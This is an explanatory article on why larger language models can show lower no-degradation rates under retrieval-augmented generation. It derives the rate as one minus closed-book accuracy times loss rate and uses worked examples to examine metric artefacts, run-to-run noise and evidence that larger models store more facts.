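# Why larger language models can show lower retrieval robustness than smaller ones

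## What retrieval adds to a language model and what retrieval robustness means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for text relevant to a question and adds that text to a language model's prompt before the model answers. Retrieval usually raises accuracy, but it also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* that this can happen more often with larger models than with smaller ones. Retrieval robustness is how reliably a model avoids giving worse answers when retrieved documents are added to its prompt, when more of them are added, or when their order changes.

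Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on its parameters, also called weights. These are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts over a huge amount of text until the model predicts text well. In the process, the weights come to store a good deal of factual information. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights with no documents in the prompt. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge stops growing when training ends. It also doesn't cover a client's private files or yesterday's news.

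Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, express the difference with two formulas. A plain model with parameters $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y = f_\theta(x)$. With retrieval, a search first finds some text $z$, and the output becomes $y = f_\theta(x, z)$. If the model isn't retrained, $\theta$ is the same in both formulas, so any change in the answer comes from $z$ or from chance, since models often pick their words partly at random.

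The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). Their system searched Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks, and passed the best matches to a text generator with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, it gave the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best "closed-book" model in their comparison, which answered without documents, scored 36.6% with 11 billion parameters. So retrieval can make up for a large difference in model size. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator together, whereas developers now usually just paste the passages into an existing model's prompt.

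### One question, two routes

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B, "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" Llama-2-13B is a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and General Hospital is an American soap opera.

On the first route, the prompt contains only the question and perhaps a line of instructions, so the model answers from its weights alone. Here it correctly answered "Steve Burton".

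In the second route, a retriever compares the question with every passage in the collection, scores each one, and returns the few with the highest scores, in order. Software then adds those passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model answers. The instructions often change as well. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, adds a warning that the retrieved text may not help and the instruction "When the context is unhelpful, answer it with your own knowledge."

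For the soap-opera question, the retrieved passage was about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a different character, Cooper Barrett. Jason is the name of the actor in this passage, not of the character he played. With this passage in its prompt, Llama-2-13B got the question wrong.

### Why retrievers return passages that miss the answer

The older kind of retriever matches keywords. BM25, the standard method, scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for passage length. It takes little compute and works well with unusual names, but it can't match "bad guy" in a question to "villain" in a passage.

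In dense retrieval, a neural network converts the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives an example of each kind of retriever failing. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 ranked a passage about British Cycling first because it repeated the words "England" and "Ireland". The dense retriever found the Irish Sea. For the question of who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, the dense retriever returned the biography of an unrelated Norwegian actor, Pål Sverre Hagen, while BM25 matched the rare name and found the right passage.

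This happens in both cases because the score measures how much a passage resembles the question, in words or in meaning, which is only a rough guide to whether the passage answers it. A basic retriever set to return twenty passages also returns twenty however poor the best of them is. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer somewhere in the top twenty passages for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. Even the better method therefore returned twenty passages without the answer for more than a fifth of the questions.

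Passages of this sort do more harm than random text, because they look right. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, illustrate the point with the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born and a passage that gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln. To measure how misleading a passage is, they show a model the question together with one irrelevant passage and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

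$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

where $q$ is the question and $p$ the passage. Irrelevant passages near the top of a retriever's ranking scored higher on this measure than those further down. Amiraz and colleagues' explanation is that a passage good enough to fool the retriever has a fair chance of fooling the model too.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, applied the measure to ordinary search results. For over 60% of questions, the top ten passages from dense retrieval included at least one with a distracting effect above 0.8. Better retrieval systems found more relevant passages but also returned more distracting ones.

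That 60% needs some care, because a model that ignores the instruction and answers from its weights will also fail to output "NO-RESPONSE", and will get a high score without having been misled. For this reason, Amiraz and colleagues use the score only to rank passages for the same question, but a fixed cut-off of 0.8 doesn't avoid the problem. The effect on answer accuracy is a better guide. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, one relevant passage among several weak distractors, it answered about 80% of questions correctly. Replacing one weak distractor with a strong one lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points. In an earlier experiment, in *The Power of Noise* (2024), adding one distracting document to a prompt that already contained the right one cut accuracy by as much as 25%. The size of the drop varies a lot with the set-up, but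 distractors can reduce accuracy even when the prompt contains the answer.

### Four possible outcomes

A model can answer the same question with and without retrieval, and each answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without retrieval** | Right both times | Lost |
| **Wrong without retrieval** | Corrected | Wrong both times |

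The soap-opera question is an example of a lost answer. People use retrieval to get corrected answers. "Right both times" includes cases where the passages supported what the model could already recall and cases where they were useless but did no harm. Passages can also help without containing the answer. On Natural Questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% of questions right when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, relying on its weights or on clues in the text.

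Accuracy shows only the net effect of retrieval. If retrieval corrects fifteen answers in a hundred and loses five, accuracy rises by ten points and the five losses are hidden. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the effect on each question, using Falcon3-10B, a model with 10 billion parameters, and BM25 for retrieval. The average effect was positive on all three of their datasets, but on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one article, over 30% of questions scored lower with retrieval. Most of these are probably not lost answers in the sense of the table, because the study scored answers on a continuous scale of similarity to the reference answer, so a correct answer with slightly different wording can count as a decline.

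Even a strict right-or-wrong count is a bit noisy. Yoran and colleagues manually reviewed 240 cases in which Llama-2-13B answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly when given low-ranked or random passages. The retrieved text had caused the error in 73% of these cases, and the rest had some other explanation.

The same exercise suggests how an added passage can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On Natural Questions, when the passage was a low-ranked search result, the wrong answer appeared in it 77% of the time, which suggests that the model mostly copied it. With random passages, this happened only 37% of the time. In the remaining cases, the irrelevant text led the model to a wrong answer that the text didn't contain.

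### What counts as robust

Yoran and colleagues define a retrieval-robust model by two conditions. Relevant retrieved text "should improve model performance", and irrelevant retrieved text "should not hurt model performance". In the table's terms, the first condition requires corrected answers and the second rules out lost answers.

Llama-2-13B did not meet the second condition. Random passages lowered its accuracy on all five datasets that Yoran and colleagues tested, by more than 10 points on average. Even the top Google result lowered it on two of them, StrategyQA and Fermi. Questions in these datasets, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, require the model to work out the steps itself, and there may be no passage that states the answer.

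The definition is sensible but hard to apply outside a laboratory, because someone has to decide which passages are relevant, and real search results mix relevant and irrelevant ones. Cao and colleagues therefore dropped the distinction. They took whatever the retriever returned and checked, for each question, whether the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it. The no-degradation rate is the share of cases that pass this check. It tests the model and the retriever together, so a model can fail because the search results were bad. This matters less when comparing models, provided they all get the same passages.

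### Model size and inverse scaling

The size of a language model is its number of parameters. Developers who release their models' weights state the size, often in the name, as in Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service, rarely publish it. Cao and colleagues' charts give sizes for the Llama and Mistral models, from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, but only product names for OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For closed models, "larger" therefore means the higher and usually more expensive tier of a product line, such as GPT-5 compared with its cheaper variants. Using tier to judge size is reasonable but still a guess, and tiers may also differ in how the company trained them.

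Differences in training can also confound comparisons between open models. On Natural Questions, Yoran and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with a version of Llama-2-13B that they had trained further on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Without retrieval, the larger model scored higher, 38.4% to 34.1%. With the top Google result in the prompt, the smaller model led 45.7% to 42.4%. Because only the smaller model had the extra training, this shows that size alone doesn't guarantee good use of retrieved text, but not that greater size impairs it.

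Larger models do better than smaller ones on most tests. Inverse scaling is the opposite pattern, in which larger models score worse on some measure. Cao and colleagues use the term for one of their findings, that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had higher retrieval robustness than the 70-billion-parameter one. Their measure of robustness also covers the effects of adding more documents and of changing their order, but the no-degradation rate accounted for most of this trend.

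It seems odd that retrieval would harm more of the larger models' answers. In the same experiments, larger models usually gave more correct answers than smaller ones when they had documents in the prompt, so they do not seem to be worse at using documents.

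## The argument in numbers: only a correct answer can be lost

Cao and colleagues explain the lower robustness of larger models by what those models already know. A larger model answers more questions correctly without retrieval, so "RAG will have a higher baseline to beat", and retrieval is more likely to make things worse. Written out in full, the argument has two premises:

1. Larger models answer more questions correctly from memory.
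2. Retrieval turns some of those correct answers into wrong ones, and larger models don't resist this well enough to make up for having more correct answers at risk.

Retrieval therefore changes a correct answer to a wrong one on a larger share of all questions in larger models, which gives them a lower no-degradation rate (NDR).

The conclusion needs both premises, but Cao and colleagues state the first and leave the second implicit. If a larger model never lost a correct answer, its NDR would be perfect no matter how many correct answers it started with.

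### Deriving the condition

Suppose every answer is simply right or wrong. Three rates then describe what retrieval does. Closed-book accuracy, $a$, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval. The loss rate, $d$, is the share of those correct answers that turn wrong with retrieval. The correction rate, $g$, is the share of the wrong answers that turn correct. Together they give the size of each of the four possible outcomes:

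| Outcome | Share of all questions | At least as good with retrieval? |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | $a(1-d)$ | Yes |
| Lost | $ad$ | No |
| Corrected | $(1-a)g$ | Yes |
| Wrong both times | $(1-a)(1-g)$ | Yes |

Only lost answers fail the check, because a wrong answer can't get any worse. So

$$\text{NDR} = 1 - ad$$

NDR doesn't depend on the correction rate $g$, so a model that uses documents to fix half of its errors gets the same NDR as an otherwise identical model that fixes none of them.

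The formula still holds when researchers try many retrieval set-ups. Cao and colleagues used six document counts, three document orders and two retrievers, so for each question they compared 36 answers with retrieval to a single answer without it. That single answer is the same in every comparison, so $a$ doesn't change, and $d$ is the average loss rate over the 36 set-ups.

Now take a small model (S) and a large one (L). The large model has the lower NDR exactly when $a_L d_L > a_S d_S$, which rearranges to

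$$\frac{a_L}{a_S} > \frac{d_S}{d_L}$$

The left side is the factor by which closed-book accuracy rises with size, and the right side is the factor by which the loss rate falls. A model with twice the closed-book accuracy needs less than half the loss rate to get a better NDR. If the loss rate doesn't change with size, the model with higher closed-book accuracy has the lower NDR.

### An invented example

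Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Without retrieval, the small model gets 300 right and the large one 600. With retrieval, the small model loses 20% of its correct answers and the large one loses 12%. Each model also corrects half of its wrong answers.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy ($a$) | 30% | 60% |
| Loss rate ($d$) | 20% | 12% |
| Correction rate ($g$) | 50% | 50% |
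| Lost share ($ad$) | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| NDR | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Corrected share ($(1-a)g$) | 35% | 20% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Net benefit of retrieval | +29.0 points | +12.8 points |

The large model keeps a larger share of its correct answers and is much more accurate with documents in the prompt, but it has the lower NDR. Its closed-book accuracy is twice as high, while its loss rate is lower by a factor of only 1.67, so it loses 72 answers where the small model loses 60. It would need a loss rate of 10% to match the small model's NDR.

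So inverse scaling in NDR can appear even when larger models are clearly less easily misled than smaller ones.

### Two meanings of "a higher baseline to beat"

The phrase could mean that a knowledgeable model has more answers to lose, which makes $ad$ larger. It could also mean that such a model has fewer errors to fix, which makes $(1-a)g$ smaller. Only lost answers affect NDR, but the net benefit of retrieval depends on both quantities:

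$$\text{Net benefit} = (1-a)g - ad$$

In the example, the net benefit of retrieval is 16.2 points smaller for the large model. Fewer corrected answers account for 15 of those points, and extra lost answers for just 1.2. Attributing the smaller benefit to documents damaging the large model's answers would therefore be almost entirely wrong.

Both effects also appear in self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer and may revise it. On the materials-science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction lowered performance by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. *MatSciBench* attributes the smaller drop on hard questions to their having fewer correct answers to spoil and more real errors to fix.

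Retrieval raises accuracy overall when $(1-a)g$ is greater than $ad$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{g}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For retrieval to raise accuracy, the correction rate has to be more than 1.5 times the loss rate at a closed-book accuracy of 60%, and more than 9 times at 90%. The large model in the example has a ratio of about 4.2, so retrieval helps it. If its closed-book accuracy were 90% and its two rates stayed the same, retrieval would correct the answers to 5% of questions and lose correct answers to 10.8%, so accuracy would fall by 5.8 points. In practice the rates would probably change, because the remaining 10% of questions would tend to be obscure, and good documents for them may also be harder to find.

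Solving for $a$ gives the break-even accuracy, $g/(g+d)$, above which retrieval does more harm than good. It is about 71% for the small model's rates and 81% for the large model's. The same expression appears in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) as the accuracy a model approaches when it repeatedly revises its answer to a question, the level at which each round makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

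Retrieval can lower a model's overall accuracy even when the model knows few of the answers. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model that knew 18.5% of the answers. Retrieval raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the questions the model didn't know and cut it by 51.2 points on those it did. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, the gains came to 6.5 points and the losses to 9.5, so overall accuracy fell by 3 points.

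Here $g/d$ is about 0.16, and it would have to be above 0.23 for retrieval to raise accuracy. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate the losses, since it counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the reference. Still, the example shows that retrieval can lower accuracy even without a high baseline if the loss rate is very high.

Work on self-correction has used this kind of accounting for some time. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy after revision into correct answers kept and wrong answers fixed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) adds a gate, which allows revision only when the model's confidence is below a threshold:

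$$\Delta = (1-a) \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot r - a \cdot \text{FPR} \cdot d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy, $r$ is the repair rate (the counterpart of $g$), TPR is the share of wrong answers that the gate sends for revision, and FPR is the share of correct answers it sends. With no gate, TPR and FPR are both 1, and the equation reduces to the one above. A good gate shrinks the second term much more than the first, so even a very knowledgeable model can avoid the losses if the gate identifies which answers to leave alone.

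### Is the pattern an artefact of the metric?

A sceptic could say that NDR simply penalises knowledge. A model that gets every question wrong without retrieval has $a = 0$ and therefore a perfect NDR, however it uses the retrieved documents.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. A model can't lose more correct answers than it has, so its NDR can't fall below $1-a$. If its closed-book accuracy is 10%, its NDR will be at least 90%, even if retrieval ruins every correct answer. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 60% could fall to 40%. Cao and colleagues describe scores of 80% as strong robustness, but any model with a closed-book accuracy of 20% or less will score at least 80% on NDR, however retrieval affects its answers.

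Other researchers have found similar limits. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text before test questions and measured how much each model's performance on individual questions changed. GPT-4.1 looked very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, but it answered only 3.8% of them correctly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its stability could partly reflect a lack of room to change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which high accuracy leaves little room for change. It examines how often reordering the options in multiple-choice tests changes a model's answer, and there the limit alone can create a correlation between accuracy and stability. The proposed remedy is to divide the rate of change by the maximum that accuracy allows. For NDR, the equivalent is to divide the lost share $ad$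 by its maximum, $a$, which gives the loss rate $d$.

How much this can matter is clear from an experiment by Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* They tested how a model's answer changed when they added a stored record of an earlier web page visit, called a memory, to its prompt. Some memories contained the answer, and others came from random pairings of memories and questions. The random memories turned about 3.0% of all answers from right to wrong, and the memories with the answer about 1.4%, so by lost share the random ones look twice as harmful. But the model had been right more often to begin with on the questions paired with random memories, 20.5% of the time compared with 11.5%. Among answers that were right beforehand, the loss rates were 14.5% and 12.5%, which is no real difference. (The 12.5% is two cases out of 16, so it could easily have come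 out quite differently.)

The sceptic is right that a lower NDR doesn't show a model to be more fragile, but the lost answers still matter to anyone who switches retrieval on. Suppose a company adds retrieval to an assistant that has been answering from memory. With the numbers from the invented example, its customers would get 72 new errors per 1,000 questions with the large model and 60 with the small one. The large model would also correctly answer 200 questions it used to get wrong, but that would be little comfort to customers who used to get correct answers and no longer do.

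Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) make this point about software updates in *Positive-Congruent Training*. In their example, a new version of a photo-organising program may make fewer mistakes overall, but each new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward. They use the term "negative flip rate" for the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old version is the model without retrieval and the new version is the model with it, the negative flip rate is the lost share.

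The lost share also measures how much accuracy could be recovered. If someone could always pick the better of a model's answers with and without retrieval, accuracy would be exactly $ad$ higher than with retrieval on every question. The large model's accuracy would rise from 72.8% to 80%. Cao and colleagues found that retrieval made the answers of Mistral-Large, a 123-billion-parameter model, worse on about 14% of questions, so picking the better answer could recover a lot there too.

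A developer who has already decided to use retrieval and is choosing between the two models has little need for this analysis. The large model answers 72.8% of questions correctly and the small one 59%, so the large model is the better choice unless cost or speed matters more.

### Answers lost by chance

The formulas so far treat each question as known or unknown. In reality a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let $p$ be the probability that it answers correctly without retrieval. If researchers simply ask the question twice, still without retrieval, the chance of a correct answer followed by a wrong one is

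$$p(1-p)$$

This probability is zero when the model always or never gets the question right, and it peaks at 25% when $p = 0.5$. Suppose that $p = 0.5$ for 20% of the questions and that the model is completely consistent on the rest. Then $0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%$ of all questions count as lost, and NDR is 95%, even though there was no retrieval. Another 5% count as corrected. On average, chance therefore increases the lost share but does not change the net benefit.

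Chance alone could even produce inverse scaling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is a model's accuracy, describes well how the model's success probability $p$ varies between questions. Under that distribution, the average of $p(1-p)$ is $a(1-a)/2$. If nothing changed but the run, a model with 30% accuracy would then go from right to wrong on 10.5% of questions, and a model with 60% accuracy on 12%. The more accurate model's NDR would be 1.5 points lower, slightly more than the gap in the invented example. The effect reverses at high accuracy, where a model with 90% accuracy would lose only 4.5% of questions on a rerun.

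Those figures are for models that generate text with a normal amount of randomness. Cao and colleagues ran each set-up once with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word. This removes most of the variation, but small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change an answer.

Measurements of what remains vary widely. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three hosted models at temperature 0, which corresponds to greedy decoding, on tasks that required calling software tools. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed outcome in at least one rerun. Yang and colleagues found perfect agreement between repeated runs within one session, but 82 of 1,124 scores (7.3%) changed when they sent identical requests a day later. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), which studied AI agents using websites,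 rerunning an identical condition changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks. Changes in the websites could explain some of that, so the result is a poor guide to question answering. If about half of the changes go from right to wrong, Yang and colleagues' 7.3% would mean a lost share of 3% to 4% from rerunning alone, more than half of the small model's lost share in the example.

Greedy decoding can also make a model look certain when two answers are almost equally likely, because it gives the same one every time. A slight change to the prompt may then switch the answer. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning typically moved scores by 5 to 21 points, compared with about 1 point or less for rerunning them unchanged. Retrieval always changes the prompt, so some answers may be lost because text was added, largely regardless of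 what it says.

Zhang and colleagues measured this more directly. They put 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of made-up letter strings in front of each question and sampled 20 answers with this text and 20 without it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its chance of getting an individual question right rose or fell by 6.1 points on average. They estimated that resampling alone would produce 3.7 of those points, leaving 2.4 for the effect of the meaningless text.

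The number of questions also limits how small a difference a test can detect. If each invented model answered 1,500 questions once with retrieval and once without, and the two models' results were independent, the difference in NDR would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily be luck. It would take around 3,300 questions to make that gap statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Giving both models the same questions and averaging over several runs can greatly reduce the number needed. In Wang's example of a test with 164 programming problems, those two steps together cut the smallest detectable difference between models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

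### Graded scores and tiny drops

The identity $\text{NDR} = 1 - ad$ depends on right-or-wrong scoring. Many tests give partial credit instead, and NDR then counts any fall in the score, however small, as a degradation.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Cao and colleagues score one dataset, WixQA, by ROUGE-2 recall, the share of two-word sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Suppose the reference answer contains 40 such sequences, and the model's answer includes 20 of them without retrieval and 19 with it, perhaps because the model wrote "click the button" instead of "press the button". The score falls from 0.50 to 0.475. In NDR, this drop counts the same as a fall from 1 to 0.

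If scores are fine-grained enough that ties are rare, and retrieval has no effect on quality, then roughly half the answers will score slightly lower by chance, and NDR will be close to 50%. Cao and colleagues report low robustness on WixQA, and these tiny drops probably explain part of it. They also make NDR on such a dataset hard to compare with NDR on one with right-or-wrong scoring. A simple fix is to ignore drops below some threshold, though the choice of threshold is a bit arbitrary.

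With graded scores, a wrong answer can also get worse. A model that scores 0.2 on a question without retrieval can score 0.1 with it. Low closed-book accuracy therefore protects a model less than it does under right-or-wrong scoring, which weakens the argument from a higher baseline.

### Comparing the measures

The measures disagree about which of the two invented models does better:

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Better |
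|---|---|---|---|
| NDR | 94.0% | 92.8% | Small |
| Loss rate | 20% | 12% | Large |
| Relative negative flip rate | 0.49 | 0.44 | Large |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 59.0% | 72.8% | Large |
| NDR × accuracy with retrieval | 0.55 | 0.68 | Large |

The easiest improvement is to report the loss rate and closed-book accuracy beside NDR, since calculating NDR already requires the data for both. The loss rate alone isn't enough, because the share of all questions on which a correct answer is lost also depends on closed-book accuracy. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports the loss rate as "Parametric Suppression Rate", averaging 6.7% across models on scientific questions. At that rate, a model that knew 30% of the answers would lose correct answers on 2.0% of all questions, and one that knew 80% would lose them on 5.4%.

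The choice of denominator can make a loss look small or large. *Return or Revise?* (2026) examines a system that drafts an answer to a question and then revises it. Revision spoiled 3.05% to 3.33% of all drafts. But only correct drafts can be spoiled, and among those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, revision spoiled 16.5% to 21.1%, depending on the retrieval method.

Yan and colleagues' relative negative flip rate makes a different adjustment. It divides the lost share by what one would expect if the errors with retrieval fell on known and unknown questions alike. With $A$ for accuracy with retrieval, this is

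$$\frac{ad}{a(1-A)} = \frac{d}{1-A}$$

A value of 1 would mean that knowing an answer beforehand gave no protection. The large model does slightly better on this measure, but its advantage is much smaller than on the loss rate because this measure also accounts for the model's lower overall error rate.

Loss rates can also mislead when the models differ in size, because they cover different questions. Suppose the large model knows all 300 answers that the small model knows and 300 harder ones. It might lose 15 of the shared answers and 57 of the harder ones, for the same total of 72. Its loss rate on the shared questions would be 5%, compared with the small model's 20%, and its overall rate of 12% would understate how much better it retains the same knowledge. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models know solves this. The restricted comparison is a good test of whether size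 makes a model more fragile, but a bad estimate of how many errors users will see, because it leaves out the harder questions, where most of the large model's losses are.

Researchers who select "known" questions also need to allow for lucky guesses, because many answers that are right by luck in one run will be wrong in the next, with or without documents. Zhang and colleagues handle a similar problem by using one set of runs to select the worst-affected questions and a separate set to measure the effect on them. The same approach would work here, with one closed-book run used to select the known questions and another as the baseline.

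Repeating the closed-book run also shows how many answers the model loses with no retrieval involved. It is cheap. In a design like Cao and colleagues', with 36 retrieval set-ups, a second closed-book run would add less than 3% to the number of answers, and the prompts are short because they contain no documents. Subtracting the rerun's lost share from the lost share with retrieval gives a better estimate of the damage, but not a perfect one. If $q$ is the probability of a correct answer with retrieval, the subtraction gives, for each question,

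$$p(1-q) - p(1-p) = p(p-q)$$

The drop in accuracy on a question is positive when retrieval lowers the chance of a correct answer and negative when retrieval raises it. Improvements on questions that the model was unsure about therefore offset some of the harm in the average. To separate the harm from the improvements, researchers need to run each question several times both with and without retrieval.

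Cao and colleagues' revision also includes performance-weighted robustness, which combines robustness and accuracy in one score. The simplest way to do this for NDR is to multiply the two:

$$\text{NDR} \times A = (1-ad)\,[a(1-d) + (1-a)g]$$

With the combined score, a model that is always wrong gets 0 instead of 100%, and the large model in the example scores much higher than the small one. But very different models can get the same score. A model that never loses an answer and has 60% accuracy with retrieval scores 0.60, and so does one that loses answers on 20% of all questions but reaches 75% accuracy by correcting many others. A hospital or law firm adding retrieval to an existing system would want to know which it was getting. And because accuracy usually varies much more between models than NDR does, the combined score will mostly rank them by accuracy, which developers measure anyway.

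## First premise: larger models answer more questions from memory

The more steeply closed-book accuracy rises with size, the more a larger model stands to lose. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 factual questions. Some questions covered famous facts and others the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation between models.

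The fitted line predicts an accuracy of about 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 54% for one with 70 billion. Cao and colleagues found inverse scaling between two Llama 3 models of those sizes. With these accuracies, the larger model has the lower NDR unless its loss rate is at least 28% below the smaller model's. A different mix of questions would change the 28% threshold.

Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't, which removed about 15% of the candidates. This filter creates some of the link between size and accuracy, but probably not much, because size still accounted for 90% of the variation across ten models on SimpleQA, which doesn't use the filter.

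A more serious worry is that developers train models of different sizes on different data. The Pythia models avoid this problem because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained every size on the same text in the same order. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the Pythia models' accuracy on six kinds of fact, including capitals and official languages, rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models rose from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion.

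### Why more parameters hold more facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured storage directly by training models on biographies of invented people. Because the facts were random, a model could get them right only by storing them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information each fact contained. For example, a birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so it takes $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits to record.

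Models of many sizes and shapes could store about 2 bits per parameter, or one birth date per eight parameters, when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Yet 70-billion-parameter models know much more than 7-billion-parameter ones, partly because real training text is much messier than the invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Few models get close to their theoretical capacity, so extra parameters still help.

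Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. They trained very small models on each fact up to 40,000 times, with much more tuning than earlier studies. The number of facts a model could store perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the length of the vectors it uses internally), much faster than proportional growth. However, their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts, and most facts in real text appear far fewer than 40,000 times. Larger models store more under both results.

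*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why size matters most for rarer facts. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions in its internal vectors, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. The model can recall a fact once its signal is stronger than the interference.

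To test this, Smith and colleagues asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. They fitted the results with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation. Going by the two coefficients, a topic with ten times as many works gives about the same improvement as a model twice the size. The fit is consistent with the interference account but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

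### Scores within model families

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models without search on 1,000 obscure questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The researchers deliberately kept questions that leading models of the time had got wrong, so the scores are low.

| Model | Questions attempted | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted |
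|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.2% | 10.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 10.2% | 12.1% |

Within each family, the models in higher product tiers answered more questions correctly from memory, which fits the premise. The smaller GPT-5 models declined to answer more than half of the questions, which exaggerates their gap with GPT-5. But if GPT-5 Mini had done as well on the questions it skipped as on those it attempted, it would have scored 42.8%, still 8 points behind GPT-5. The Gemini models attempted most questions, so the difference between their scores mainly reflects knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered over five times as many questions correctly as Flash Lite, so it would need a loss rate less than a fifth of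 Flash Lite's to get a better NDR.

Meta's Llama models show the same pattern. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model passed every check, compared with 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion.

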